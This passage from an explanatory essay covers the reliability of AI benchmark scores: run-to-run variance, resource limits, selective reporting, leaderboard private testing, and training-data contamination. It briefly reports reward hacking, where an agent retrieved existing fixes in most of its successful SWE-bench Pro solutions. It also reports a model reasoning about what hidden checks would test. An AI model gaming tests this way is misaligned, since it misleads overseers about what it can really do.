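Differences of this size between runs had misled researchers about their own progress. The OpenRS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% over DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B on several tests. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested all the models under the same conditions, the three OpenRS models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME'24, and none was significantly better than the starting model. DeepScaleR, built from the same starting model, averaged 37.0% and also improved on other tests, so some of the published progress was real.

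The team also ran the same models on five computing clusters. One model's average AIME'24 score differed by up to 8 points between clusters, and another's by up to 6. If each average covers ten runs, as most in the paper do, the highest and lowest of five averages would typically differ by about 4 points by chance alone, so hardware probably explains only part of the difference.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests as small as AIME'24. The models in their study had at most 7 billion parameters and solved about half of the AIME'24 problems at best. If a frontier model solves nearly all of the problems every time, its score can vary only a little between runs.

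### Machine resources and time limits

Agents work through many steps with tools, so their scores also depend on the computers they use. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a computer's command line. It kept the harness and tasks fixed and compared six settings for machine resources, from strict enforcement of the benchmark's recommended amounts to no cap. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than with strict enforcement, a statistically significant difference.

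Two effects produced this rise. Under strict limits, 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, often when an agent briefly needed more memory than its allowance. Raising the allowance to about three times the recommended amount made the test more stable, cutting these errors to 2.1%. It did not significantly change the score, since most of the affected attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points. The extra memory made the test easier by letting the agent use methods that the strict limits ruled out, such as installing large software packages.

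In a second experiment, with ten attempts at each of 227 SWE-bench problems, five times the usual memory raised the score by 1.54 points. The engineers also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because the model's servers responded more slowly when busy, but they did not measure this.

Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points on agent leaderboards unless the test conditions are documented and matched. This rule of thumb is based on a spread of just under 2 points across moderate resource settings on one benchmark. A 4-point lead could still come from a difference in machine resources if one evaluator set tight limits on them and another set none.

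Resource limits can also make solvable tasks look impossible. After Terminal-Bench (2026) revised 28 tasks for version 2.1, models succeeded on several that none had solved before. The largest gains were on tasks where outdated software, unsuitable resource limits or faulty instructions had caused the failures. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set resource limits and allowed eight hours for every task, which frontier models rarely or never exceed.

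### How much agent scores vary

The largest of these experiments is by Bjarnason and colleagues, who collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks. They combined three open models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks. A combination's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, an evaluator needs about nine runs per agent to detect a true difference of 2 points, and 36 runs to detect a difference of 1 point. These figures account only for random variation between runs on the same 500 tasks.

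Scores on other agent tests vary by very different amounts between repeats. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), scores from three complete reruns had standard deviations of 1.2 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.7 for Kimi 2.6, and the order of the two models didn't change. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports that two evaluations of one model differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks, but by about 11 on a benchmark with 50 tasks. *AgentSWE* (2026) measured the same starting agent four or five times on each of five benchmarks and found standard deviations from 4.5 to 20.8 points. Estimates from so few repeats are rough, but even a standard deviation half as large as 20.8 points would make a single run nearly useless for ranking similar agents.

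Much of this difference comes from the number of tasks and how many of them the agent solves in some runs but not others. In *AgentLens* (2026), a mid-range model was run five times under identical conditions on 32 test cases. It passed 15 every time and failed one every time, so all the variation came from the other 16.

A company that uses an agent for one job cannot average scores over hundreds of tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied this situation with 584 runs of a single task, in which agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. The score is the probability that the finished program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. In the main experiment, they ran six combinations of agent software and model 52 times each. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, larger than the spread of 0.0095 between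 the six averages. When they compared combinations using three runs of each, the weaker one scored higher 28% to 44% of the time. Reliable comparisons would have required roughly 39 to 113 runs per combination.

A larger model from the same family scored 0.0091 higher on average. That difference is more than seven standard errors from zero, so the improvement was real. But in comparisons of one run each, the smaller model scored higher 28% of the time.

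### Average success and consistent success

Two models with the same average score can differ greatly in reliability. On one task from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. Evaluators use pass@k for the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k for the probability that all k succeed. With k = 1, both equal the average success rate. If a model solves an item in 8 of 10 attempts, two attempts picked at random from those ten will include at least one success 98% of the time and two successes 62% of the time.

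If a model scores 90% on a benchmark and its attempts at each item are independent, it should solve between 43% and 90% of the items eight times in a row. The figure is 43% (0.9⁸) only if the model has a 90% chance of solving every item. It is 90% if the model always solves nine tenths of the items and never solves the rest.

On real benchmarks, a model's chance of success varies from question to question. If Claude Opus 5.5 had had the same independent 88.8% chance on every attempt in *EarthRecord*, it would have answered 70% of the questions correctly all three times and failed fewer than one question all three times. It actually answered 85% correctly all three times and failed 20 questions all three times. DeepSWE-preview, using the scaffold it was trained with, solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on an average attempt. Under the same assumption, it would have solved 0.5% of tasks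 in all five attempts, but Bjarnason and colleagues found that it solved 15.5%.

Repeated attempts at an item are not independent in practice, because a success suggests that the item is easy for the model and a failure suggests that it is hard. An ambiguous instruction or a server fault can also spoil several attempts at once. Researchers at Princeton University point out that the pattern of failures matters to users because they can build safeguards around tasks on which an agent always fails, but not around failures that occur on different tasks each time.

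*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, tested consistency on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It has 544 prompts in families of four closely related questions. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When models got credit for a family only if they were right consistently, across repeated tries and across the related questions, those five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. If each prompt gets four tries, a model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try would get all 16 tries in a family right only 61% of the time. The leading models scored well above that, so their errors would have to cluster in particular families.

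Kelly and colleagues built each family from a prompt that at least one of five calibration models had got wrong in four tries, and they also required that a failure would look absurd. This excluded easy questions that every model answers reliably, so the results do not mean that leading models fail one everyday question in seven. The benchmark shows that a model can have a high average score and still answer inconsistently, but it doesn't measure how often such failures occur in ordinary use.

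### What a report needs to state

A reader needs to know how many complete runs, or attempts per item, a score is based on before deciding how much weight to give a small lead. Some benchmarks already set a minimum. According to *DeltaSelect* (2026), the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard requires at least five attempts per task.

The report should also give the spread and say whether it is a standard deviation or a standard error. When Hochlehnert and colleagues write 28.7 ± 4.8, the 4.8 is the standard deviation of single runs. The standard error of their ten-run average is 4.8/√10, or about 1.5 points. A reader who confuses the two will misjudge the precision of the average by a factor of about three.

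Evaluators should also report what changed between runs. Five runs with new random draws but the same prompt, host and machines measure only how much the answers vary by chance. Evaluators should list the conditions that stayed fixed, including memory and time limits, and say whether anyone tested other prompts or hosts. Item-level results from every run would let readers calculate consistency themselves.

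Error bars need a label showing whether they cover variation from the choice of items, random variation in the answers, or both. Wang criticises researchers who report only the standard deviation across runs, because it leaves out variation from the choice of items. For Model A, an adequate statement might read: "80% on average over five runs of all 500 items, with the same prompt, host and machine limits; standard deviation between runs 1.2 points; 95% confidence interval ±1.1 points for these items and ±2.8 for similar items."

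## Checking which settings and results were chosen

Model A's developer could repeat its test twenty times, publish a narrow confidence interval and still mislead readers about how Model A compares with Model B. Model A's lead might come from a bigger budget or from a harness designed for it. The developer may also have run a dozen benchmarks and published only the four that Model A won. More runs don't correct for any of this, so a reader has to find out how the developer tested each model and which results it left out.

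### More computation for one model

Many models have an effort setting that controls how long they reason before answering. Each score in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a launch post from September 2026, is the highest the model got at any effort setting, so two rows of its table may come from different settings. A developer can also let its model answer each question several times. In majority voting, the most common answer counts as the model's answer. If a model has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority of five independent answers will be correct 68% of the time. If its chance is 40%, voting lowers that chance to 32%.

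Counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds can only raise a score. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether models can work out a program's logic without its source code, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 55.9% and 68.7%. OpenAI published both scores for each model. Comparing Astra's four-attempt score with Sol's single-attempt score would have increased Astra's apparent lead from 32 points to 43.

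Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026), which covers Gemini 3.5 Flash, excludes majority voting and parallel computation from its single-attempt results. Meta's Muse Spark has a mode called Contemplating, in which the harness generates solutions, has the model refine them over several rounds and combines them. According to its *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, Meta compared this mode with Gemini DeepThink on a science benchmark. DeepThink is also an extended reasoning mode, so it is a better match than a rival's ordinary single answer. When Epoch AI reran OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, it got a lower score than OpenAI had announced. One possible reason is that OpenAI used more computation.

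### Different harnesses and borrowed scores

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each launched a model in the same week of September 2026, along with its score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long coding tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 67.4%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7%, GPT-6 Astra 74.1% and Muse Spark 1.3 75.4%. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) warns that these scores do not come from one controlled experiment, although they look like a leaderboard. The companies tested their own models and took many of their rivals' scores from public leaderboards or from one another's announcements.

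Meta's 75.4% on DeepSWE is one of the better-documented figures. Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026) explains that Meta used mini-swe-agent, the same harness as the public DeepSWE leaderboard, and took the other models' scores from that leaderboard. The best of those scores was 74%. DeepSWE has only 113 tasks, so the 1.4-point lead is fewer than two tasks. Meta gave no confidence interval, but entrpi's *MiniMax-M3 on DeepSWE* reports that the leaderboard's intervals for the leading models in June were about ±4 to 5 points. The result puts Muse Spark 1.3 among the leading models but doesn't show that it is the best.

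Meta also ran the model at "max" effort, a setting it was still withholding from customers for safety testing. The table in Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* lists the previous version at 55.0%, but at the lower "xhigh" effort. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the 20-point gain came from the new model and how much from the higher setting.

Scores from different launch tables can be even less comparable. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Claude Opus 5 scored 50.3% in Meta's table and 26.9% in OpenAI's. Muse Spark 1.3 scored just under 50% in Meta's table, slightly behind Opus 5, and GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% in OpenAI's, 14.5 points ahead of Opus 5. These comparisons with Opus 5 suggest that Astra does better on the test, even though Muse Spark has the higher score. Marie attributes such discrepancies to differences in the benchmark version, harness, tools, budgets or scoring.

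Rerunning every rival model in the developer's own harness is not always fairer than quoting published scores. Meta acknowledges that its tools and instructions may not suit other companies' models. In a test of locating buttons and icons on a screen, it left out Grok 4.2's score because it suspected that the model used a different coordinate system from the one the harness expected, and a low score would have reflected that mismatch. Marie thinks quoting a published score can be better than rerunning a rival model in an unfamiliar setup, provided the source is clear and the protocol is the same.

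Small additions to a harness can also favour one model. On FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, OpenAI gave Astra an extra message telling it to follow each project's conventions, avoid unnecessary test files and write code that maintainers could merge. OpenAI published the wording, which it said resembled that of a message in its coding product and was not optimised for the test. Even with the extra message, Astra finished slightly behind Claude Fable 5 on both versions of the benchmark.

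### Choosing the items and the answer format

A developer may drop or change test items for good practical reasons and still produce a score that readers can't compare with others. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI ran only the tasks that work without internet access, and Opus 5 scored 70.2%. It scored 68.3% in Meta's table and 75.4% in Anthropic's, and OpenAI notes that Anthropic's report used modified tasks and grading.

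Meta repaired the checks for five of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Three of the checks had rejected even the official solution, and two had failed on Meta's machines because of internet access problems. The repairs make the test more accurate, but they can also raise a score by up to 1 percentage point, and a rival model's older score may have been measured without them.

The answer format can matter more than the choice of items. The Virology Capabilities Test, made by the research group SecureBio, measures how well models find problems in laboratory procedures. In its report on o3, OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) points out that SecureBio recommends a harder version, in which the model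 must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

On the harder format, o3 scored 9 points higher than o1 at troubleshooting virology experiments, but a reader of OpenAI's report, which used the easier format, would have concluded that o3 was no better. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have reached its ceiling, where better models no longer score higher. OpenAI stated which format it used, and it was not ignoring the standard method, because SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. The early version also used a slightly different question set from the final one.

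The test's format also matters when comparing models with people. When Reed and colleagues added human scores to a chart of Gemini 2.5 Pro's results, they warned readers that the virologists had taken a harder version of the test than the model had.

### Results missing from the table

If two equally good models are tested on 20 unrelated benchmarks, each will win about ten by chance. Either developer could then publish a table showing only its model's wins, with every score correct. Readers can partly guard against this by checking whether the table omits a strong rival or a benchmark the developer reported at its last launch.

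OpenAI's post calls GPT-6 Astra the best model for software engineering to date. Astra leads in three of the six coding rows in the post's table: Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE (by 0.3 points), and an internal set of database tasks. Claude models lead in the other three, including a coding index from Artificial Analysis. The table omits Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta had released the day before with a higher DeepSWE score. OpenAI did publish rows that Astra lost, so readers can see that the headline claim is stronger than the evidence supports.

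Internal benchmarks are harder to check. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, describes several from 2026 launches. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but gave no scores for other companies' models and did not say what the benchmark contains or how it was vetted. Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4.7 only with its own previous model on an internal coding evaluation. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, promoted its Composer 2.5 model with scores on its own benchmark.

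Companies have a good reason to keep some tests private, because models can't train on unpublished questions. OpenAI built one internal test from software vulnerabilities found in the previous three months because it worried that models had already seen older ones. But secrecy also lets a developer choose the tasks, grading and publication date after seeing how its model does. Ganhotra proposes that every headline score, including one from an internal benchmark, should come with an audit trail covering the results of any manual review, hidden requirements in the checks, precautions against leaks and the remaining uncertainty. A developer could supply most of that without publishing the questions.

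### The bias from reporting the best of several results

Publishing only the highest of several scores inflates the reported result, even if every test was fair. Suppose a developer tests k equally good variants of a model once each and publishes the best score. Each score is the true accuracy plus an independent error from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the standard error. So the published score is the true accuracy plus the largest of the k errors.

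Measure the errors in units of σ. Let φ(x) be the height of the standard bell curve at x, and let Φ(x) be the probability that an error is below x. For the largest error to be at x, one variant must have an error there and the other k − 1 must all have lower ones. Any of the k variants could be the highest, so the density of the largest error is k·φ(x)·Φ(x)^(k−1). Its average gives the bias:

bias = σ × c_k, where c_k = ∫ x·k·φ(x)·Φ(x)^(k−1) dx

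For ten variants, c_k is 1.54, so with a standard error of 2 points, the best score will be 3.1 points too high on average. That is as large as Model A's lead over Model B.

| Equally good variants tested | c_k | Expected bias if the standard error is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 |

The same arithmetic applies to a developer that tries ten prompts or ten random seeds. Choosing the best result can also inflate a rival's score. For many benchmarks, Meta reported the better of a rival's published score and Meta's own rerun, which would overstate the rival's score by about half a standard error if both runs measured the same thing equally well.

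Two changes make the formula more realistic. If all the variants answer the same questions, σ should include only the part of the error that differs between them, as in a paired comparison. The variants are also seldom equally good. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation of τ, luck accounts for a share σ²/(σ² + τ²) of the winner's expected lead over the average variant. With σ and τ both at 2 points, the best of ten will score about 4.4 points above the average variant's true accuracy, and half of that lead will be real.

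The developer can remove the bias by running the chosen variant again and publishing only the new score. The errors in the new run did not affect the choice, so they are as likely to lower the score as to raise it. Averaging the old run with a new one of the same size would leave half of the bias. For a claim about coding in general, the new run should also use new questions, because the chosen variant may just happen to suit the old ones.

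### Private testing on LMArena

LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings. A model rated 100 points above another is expected to win about 64% of the votes between them, excluding ties.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied records of about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies could test many variants privately and publish only the one they preferred. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, before releasing Llama 4, and ten that Google tested in the same period. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that process images. Several members of the team work at Cohere, whose models compete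 on the leaderboard.

The team also did its own private testing. It submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the confidence intervals for the identical copies overlap, so the 17-point gap is ordinary noise. This is true, but a provider exploits that noise when it keeps the higher of two ratings. The intervals of about ±21 points imply a standard error of nearly 11, so the better of two identical copies would be rated 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 21 points too high. LMArena estimates a smaller effect of around 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes.

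Both estimates are far below the largest figure in the original paper. Singh and colleagues write in one passage that privately testing ten variants gained about 100 points in their simulation, and in another that testing 20 variants gained about 50 points. A single simulation can't produce both results. LMArena points out that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers let the variants differ. By the formula above, a gain of 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of 65 points. If variants differed that much, most of the gain would come from picking a better model, which LMArena considers a legitimate use of its leaderboard.

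LMArena also argues that the bias disappears as users cast new votes. How fast it disappears depends on how many old votes still count toward the rating. If a provider chooses a variant after 2,000 votes and the leaderboard adds 2,000 more to the same pool, half of the bias remains. Reducing it to a tenth takes 18,000 new votes. Discarding the votes cast before the choice would remove the bias at once. For providers that had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena promised to label the model's rating provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. Singh and colleagues wanted stricter rules that would make every score permanently public and set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time.

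The two sides also disagree about whether providers had equal access to private testing. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories and inferred that LMArena had told only certain providers about it. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit variants if there was capacity, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere. Equal access wouldn't remove the bias, because a provider that tested 27 variants would still gain more from luck than a provider that tested one.

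### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone can download. In the launch announcement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Meta reported a rating of 1417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version", which was not the version it had released. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, and The Decoder (2025) reports that this version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters.

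The released version of Maverick ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet when LMArena tested it. A post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* puts it in 32nd place. Meta responded that it experiments with many versions of its models. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models.

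Meta launched one model using the score of another. The word "experimental" was accurate, but few readers would have understood from it that the model they could download was different. Running the experimental version again would not have exposed the problem, since voters would probably have liked its style just as much the second time.

### When the strongest settings are justified

Developers can reasonably argue for using the best settings they can find, because a capability claim is often about what a model can do, and a poor harness may hide that. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) made this case for GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games that the player has to figure out. In one of them, no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level in the official harness. When OpenAI let Sol keep its earlier reasoning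 between moves and condense long histories, it solved all six levels. The argument is even stronger for claims that rule out a capability.

GPT-6 Astra's results support OpenAI's argument. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% in the standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% in a harness with features like those OpenAI had used for Sol, at a cost of $19,000. The higher-scoring setup also cost less, so a customer would have good reason to use it.

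The comparison with other models was much weaker. OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, with a footnote about Astra's harness. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW acknowledged that Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness and that its own launch coverage had repeated the comparison without saying so. Astra leads Sol by 55 points in the standard harness, which is still a very large improvement but well short of the table's 92. The developers of Strands Agents, an open-source harness, later reported 99.95% for Opus 5 with their software. If they used puzzles as hard as ARC Prize's private ones, Astra's 70-point lead over Opus 5 came almost entirely from the harness.

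Readers can use a maximal score if they can tell what produced it and what a more ordinary setup would have achieved. The developer should name the harness and its tools, state the effort level and number of attempts, and explain how the harness picked the final answer. It should also give the score and cost at standard settings, as ARC Prize did for Astra, and say whether customers can use the stronger setup. The Terminal-Bench leaderboard avoids some of this confusion because, as Epoch AI explains, each score is for a named combination of model and agent software.

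When comparing models, the developer also needs to say who produced each rival's score and under what settings. The models should have similar budgets and run either in the same harness or each in the one that suits it best. The developer should disclose how many variants, prompts and settings it tried, and whether it ran the chosen combination again to get the published score. Without the number of attempts, a reader can't estimate how much of a narrow lead is due to selection.

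## Checking whether the model had seen the test

Even if Model A's developer runs both models in the same harness and publishes every result, Model A's score may be too high because some of the 500 test items may have been in its training data. This contamination is harder to check than settings because developers of frontier models seldom publish their training data. Researchers now often find evidence that a model was trained on some test items, but they can rarely say how many points this added to its score.

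### How a model can meet the items

In the simplest case, the training data contains an exact copy of the benchmark, because someone posted it on the web and a developer collected the page along with billions of others. The data may also contain paraphrases or translations of the items, from which a model can learn the same answers.

A model can also learn the solution to a coding task without seeing the benchmark, because the projects behind SWE-bench Verified publish their code and release notes online. OpenAI describes a task from Django, a web framework, with hidden checks that require a parameter called "edit_only", although the task description doesn't include that requirement. GPT-5.2's reasoning contained the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, along with a plan to include it because the hidden checks would test new behaviour.

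Developers may train a model on tasks that closely resemble the test, such as thousands of short Python exercises. The model gets better at such exercises without training on any test items, but its score becomes weaker evidence of general programming ability. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems. Models did much better on the problems most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%.

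Finally, an agent may find the answer during the test. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the existing fix in 63% of its successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro.

### Detection methods and what defeats them

A developer can search its own training data for the test items. The usual method is to flag items that share n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) with the training data, then compare the model's scores on flagged and unflagged items. The Llama 3 report used this method and estimated possible gains from contamination of up to 8 points on PIQA and 14 on HellaSwag, two tests of everyday reasoning, according to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024). The search misses paraphrased or translated items, because few long runs of words stay the same. The estimated gain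 is also uncertain, because flagged items may be easier.

Some benchmark makers put a canary string, a long random sequence that occurs nowhere else, in every file. Developers can then discard any document that contains it, and a model that can recite the string has probably trained on the files. The method fails when someone copies the questions without the string. It also can't protect a task taken from a public bug fix, because the original fix carries no string. OpenAI recommends that benchmark makers protect their files with passwords as well.

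Evaluators without access to the training data can show a model part of a test item and ask for the rest. If the model recalls an arbitrary detail exactly, such as the wording of a comment, it has almost certainly seen the text. Failure proves little, because a model may have learned an answer without being able to recite the question. Success can also mislead if the missing part is easy to guess. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) asked models to name the faulty file from a bug report alone, and to reproduce the original function from the report and the current file. The best accuracy at naming the file was 76%, though part of that may be ordinary inference, since bug reports often mention the component at fault.

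Evaluators can also change the names, numbers or answer order in test items and check whether the score drops. A model that memorised the original answer may repeat it even where the change makes it wrong. But a change can also make an item harder, so evaluators need to know how much an unexposed model's score would drop. A model that trained on many paraphrases of the items may show no drop after small changes.

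Evaluators can also write a twin of the benchmark, a new set of items built to the same specification. Matching the original is difficult, so it helps to compare several models. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, by Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), allows a loose comparison of this kind. It describes Soofi S, an open model from a German research consortium. Of the nine models in its main results, Soofi S came first on HumanEval with 73.8%, but fourth on LBPP, a Python test designed with contamination in mind, with 31.0%. Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture, scored 72.2% and 38.1%. Every model did worse on LBPP, so only the change in ranking suggests anything about exposure. That is weak evidence, because a 7-point gap between such scores would need about 340 problems to be significant in an unpaired comparison, and training on exercises that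 resemble HumanEval could also explain the change.

The last method uses test items that appeared after training ended. LiveCodeBench records the release date of each coding problem, so evaluators can score a model only on problems released after its training cutoff. The method fails if the developer's stated cutoff date leaves out later rounds of training, or if a new problem reworks an old one. A lower score on recent problems may also mean the problems have become harder.

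### A test set labelled as training data

The developers of Soofi S accidentally trained it on reworded test questions, as Droste and colleagues explained in the July 2026 revision of their report. The developers had meant to fill one part of the training data, called QA-base, with reworded training questions from 25 standard benchmarks, and their software selected the part of each benchmark labeled "train". GPQA has no training questions, but the site that hosts it labels its only part "train" by default. The software therefore reworded GPQA's test questions, including those in GPQA Diamond, and they ended up in QA-base in English and German.

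Outsiders noticed the questions while examining the published dataset shortly after the release. The developers then found that the same mistake had affected three other benchmarks, none of which they had used to evaluate the model. They withdrew the GPQA scores, recalculated every model's average score without GPQA and published a corrected dataset. With a closed model, nobody outside the company could have found the error by reading the data.

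The developers had tracked benchmark scores during training and had seen nothing unusual. Over the phase that included QA-base, the model's GPQA Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, a gain of 22 questions. HumanEval rose by 18.3 points and MMLU-STEM, a test of science and mathematics knowledge, by 9.0. Only a second training run without the reworded questions could show how much of the GPQA gain came from exposure. Exposure could explain at most the whole gain, unless the score would otherwise have fallen, and the model still got more than half of the questions wrong.

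The developers now check each dataset against an approved list, which addresses the cause of the error. They also screen training data for n-gram overlap with their tests, but this could still miss reworded questions.

### When contamination is detectable

An audit that finds no evidence of contamination may have examined a clean benchmark, or it may have had too little statistical power. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, worked out how to tell these apart. Suppose an evaluator measures how predictable a model finds the text of each item. Let e be the average difference between seen and unseen items, in standard deviations of the measurements for unseen items. If the model has seen a share α of the benchmark, the average over the whole benchmark shifts by αe. With m independent items, the standard error of the average is 1/√m in the same units,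 so the shift is αe√m standard errors. To detect it 80% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate, the evaluator needs about

m = (2.49/(αe))²

items. For GPQA Diamond, with 198 questions and e = 1, the smallest share that an audit would reliably detect is 18%. If e is 0.5, it is 35%. For the 500 items of SWE-bench Verified, the figures are 11% and 22%.

Real audits have less statistical power than the formula predicts, partly because the formula assumes that the evaluator knows the average for unseen items exactly. When Shihab and colleagues followed the formula in small audits, the power was between 1% and 74% instead of the intended 80%.

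They also measured how the signal depends on the kind of exposure. They continued training a 160-million-parameter model, adding four copies each of questions from SQuAD, a reading test, and compared it with the same training without the questions. Over five repeats, exact copies produced an average difference of 1.01 standard deviations, paraphrases 0.70 and copies with shuffled words 0.44. By the formula, detecting a 20% share would take about 150, 315 and 800 items respectively. Training on the answers alone left no measurable difference. If larger models behave the same way, audits of this kind could miss a model trained on a bug fix but not on the task description. The ranking is tentative, because the experiment used one very small model and fewer paraphrases than exact copies.

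The method also requires one set of texts that the model has certainly seen and another that it certainly hasn't. Outside auditors of closed models generally have neither. The sets must otherwise be comparable. In six of the team's own comparisons, a program could tell the two sets apart almost perfectly from the text alone, so the audits may have detected a difference in subject matter instead of memorization. Shihab and colleagues cite a study of 25 models in which contamination audits reached the right conclusion in only 201 of 335 cases.

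### OpenAI's probe of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI began to suspect that its models had already seen SWE-bench Verified when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In a study published in February 2026, it had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every item in the benchmark.

For each task, GPT-5 received the identifier, the description, the original human fix and the checks. It then had up to 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized. It could change the instructions and questions, write the opening words of the other model's reply, and adapt its approach to earlier answers. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had appeared, from "none" to "strong". For cases rated "strong", a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and OpenAI manually reviewed the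 examples it published.

All three models reproduced fixes or task text for some items:

- Gemini 3 Flash, asked for a Django task by its identifier, gave details of the description word for word and the complete fix, including the line numbers.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that a programmer had changed in Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted the deleted comment exactly.
- GPT-5.2 received part of a task description, which said that Django shouldn't query its database when the username is missing. It produced the two lines that the human programmer had added, which also cover a missing password.

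A model can memorize the text of a fix and still fail the task. OpenAI describes GPT-5.2's answer as the exact fix, but the model put the two lines too early in the function. Django can receive a username in a differently named field, such as `email`, and GPT-5.2's version would reject the login before checking that field.

The probe provides strong evidence of exposure, because a model is very unlikely to guess the exact wording of a comment, but it doesn't show how many points the exposure added. OpenAI did not publish the number of items with strong evidence for each model. GPT-5 was also given the answers and had 15 turns to prompt the other model's memory, while a model taking the benchmark gets no such help. OpenAI deliberately left out reasoning models, so the results may not apply to the versions with the highest scores.

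Above all, a model may have memorized the fix for a task it could have solved anyway. The description of the username task, for example, nearly states the solution. OpenAI says it found evidence that models are more likely to solve tasks they saw in training, because training exposed them to details that the descriptions omit. The "edit_only" case is a convincing example, but measuring the average effect would require equally difficult tasks that the models had not seen. The 31 nearly impossible tasks are 6.2% of the benchmark, so memorizing them can have added at most 6.2 percentage points to GPT-5.2's score, but the effect of memorizing any of the other 469 is unknown.

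OpenAI found fewer and milder cases when it probed SWE-bench Pro, and no model there produced a complete fix word for word.

### From exposure to points

A reader who has a rough idea of how many items a model had seen can adjust its score. Let R be the reported score, s the share of items seen, q the model's accuracy on those items and u its accuracy on the rest. Then R = sq + (1 − s)u, which gives

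u = (R − sq)/(1 − s)

If Model A's reported score is 80%, and it had seen 20% of the items and solves 95% of those, its accuracy on unseen items is (0.80 − 0.19)/0.80, or about 76%. The share of items seen is usually unknown, so it is better to try several values. The table gives the results for the same reported score.

| Share of items seen | If it solves 85% of seen items | If it solves 95% | If it solves 100% |
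|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.4% | 78.3% | 77.8% |
| 20% | 78.8% | 76.3% | 75.0% |
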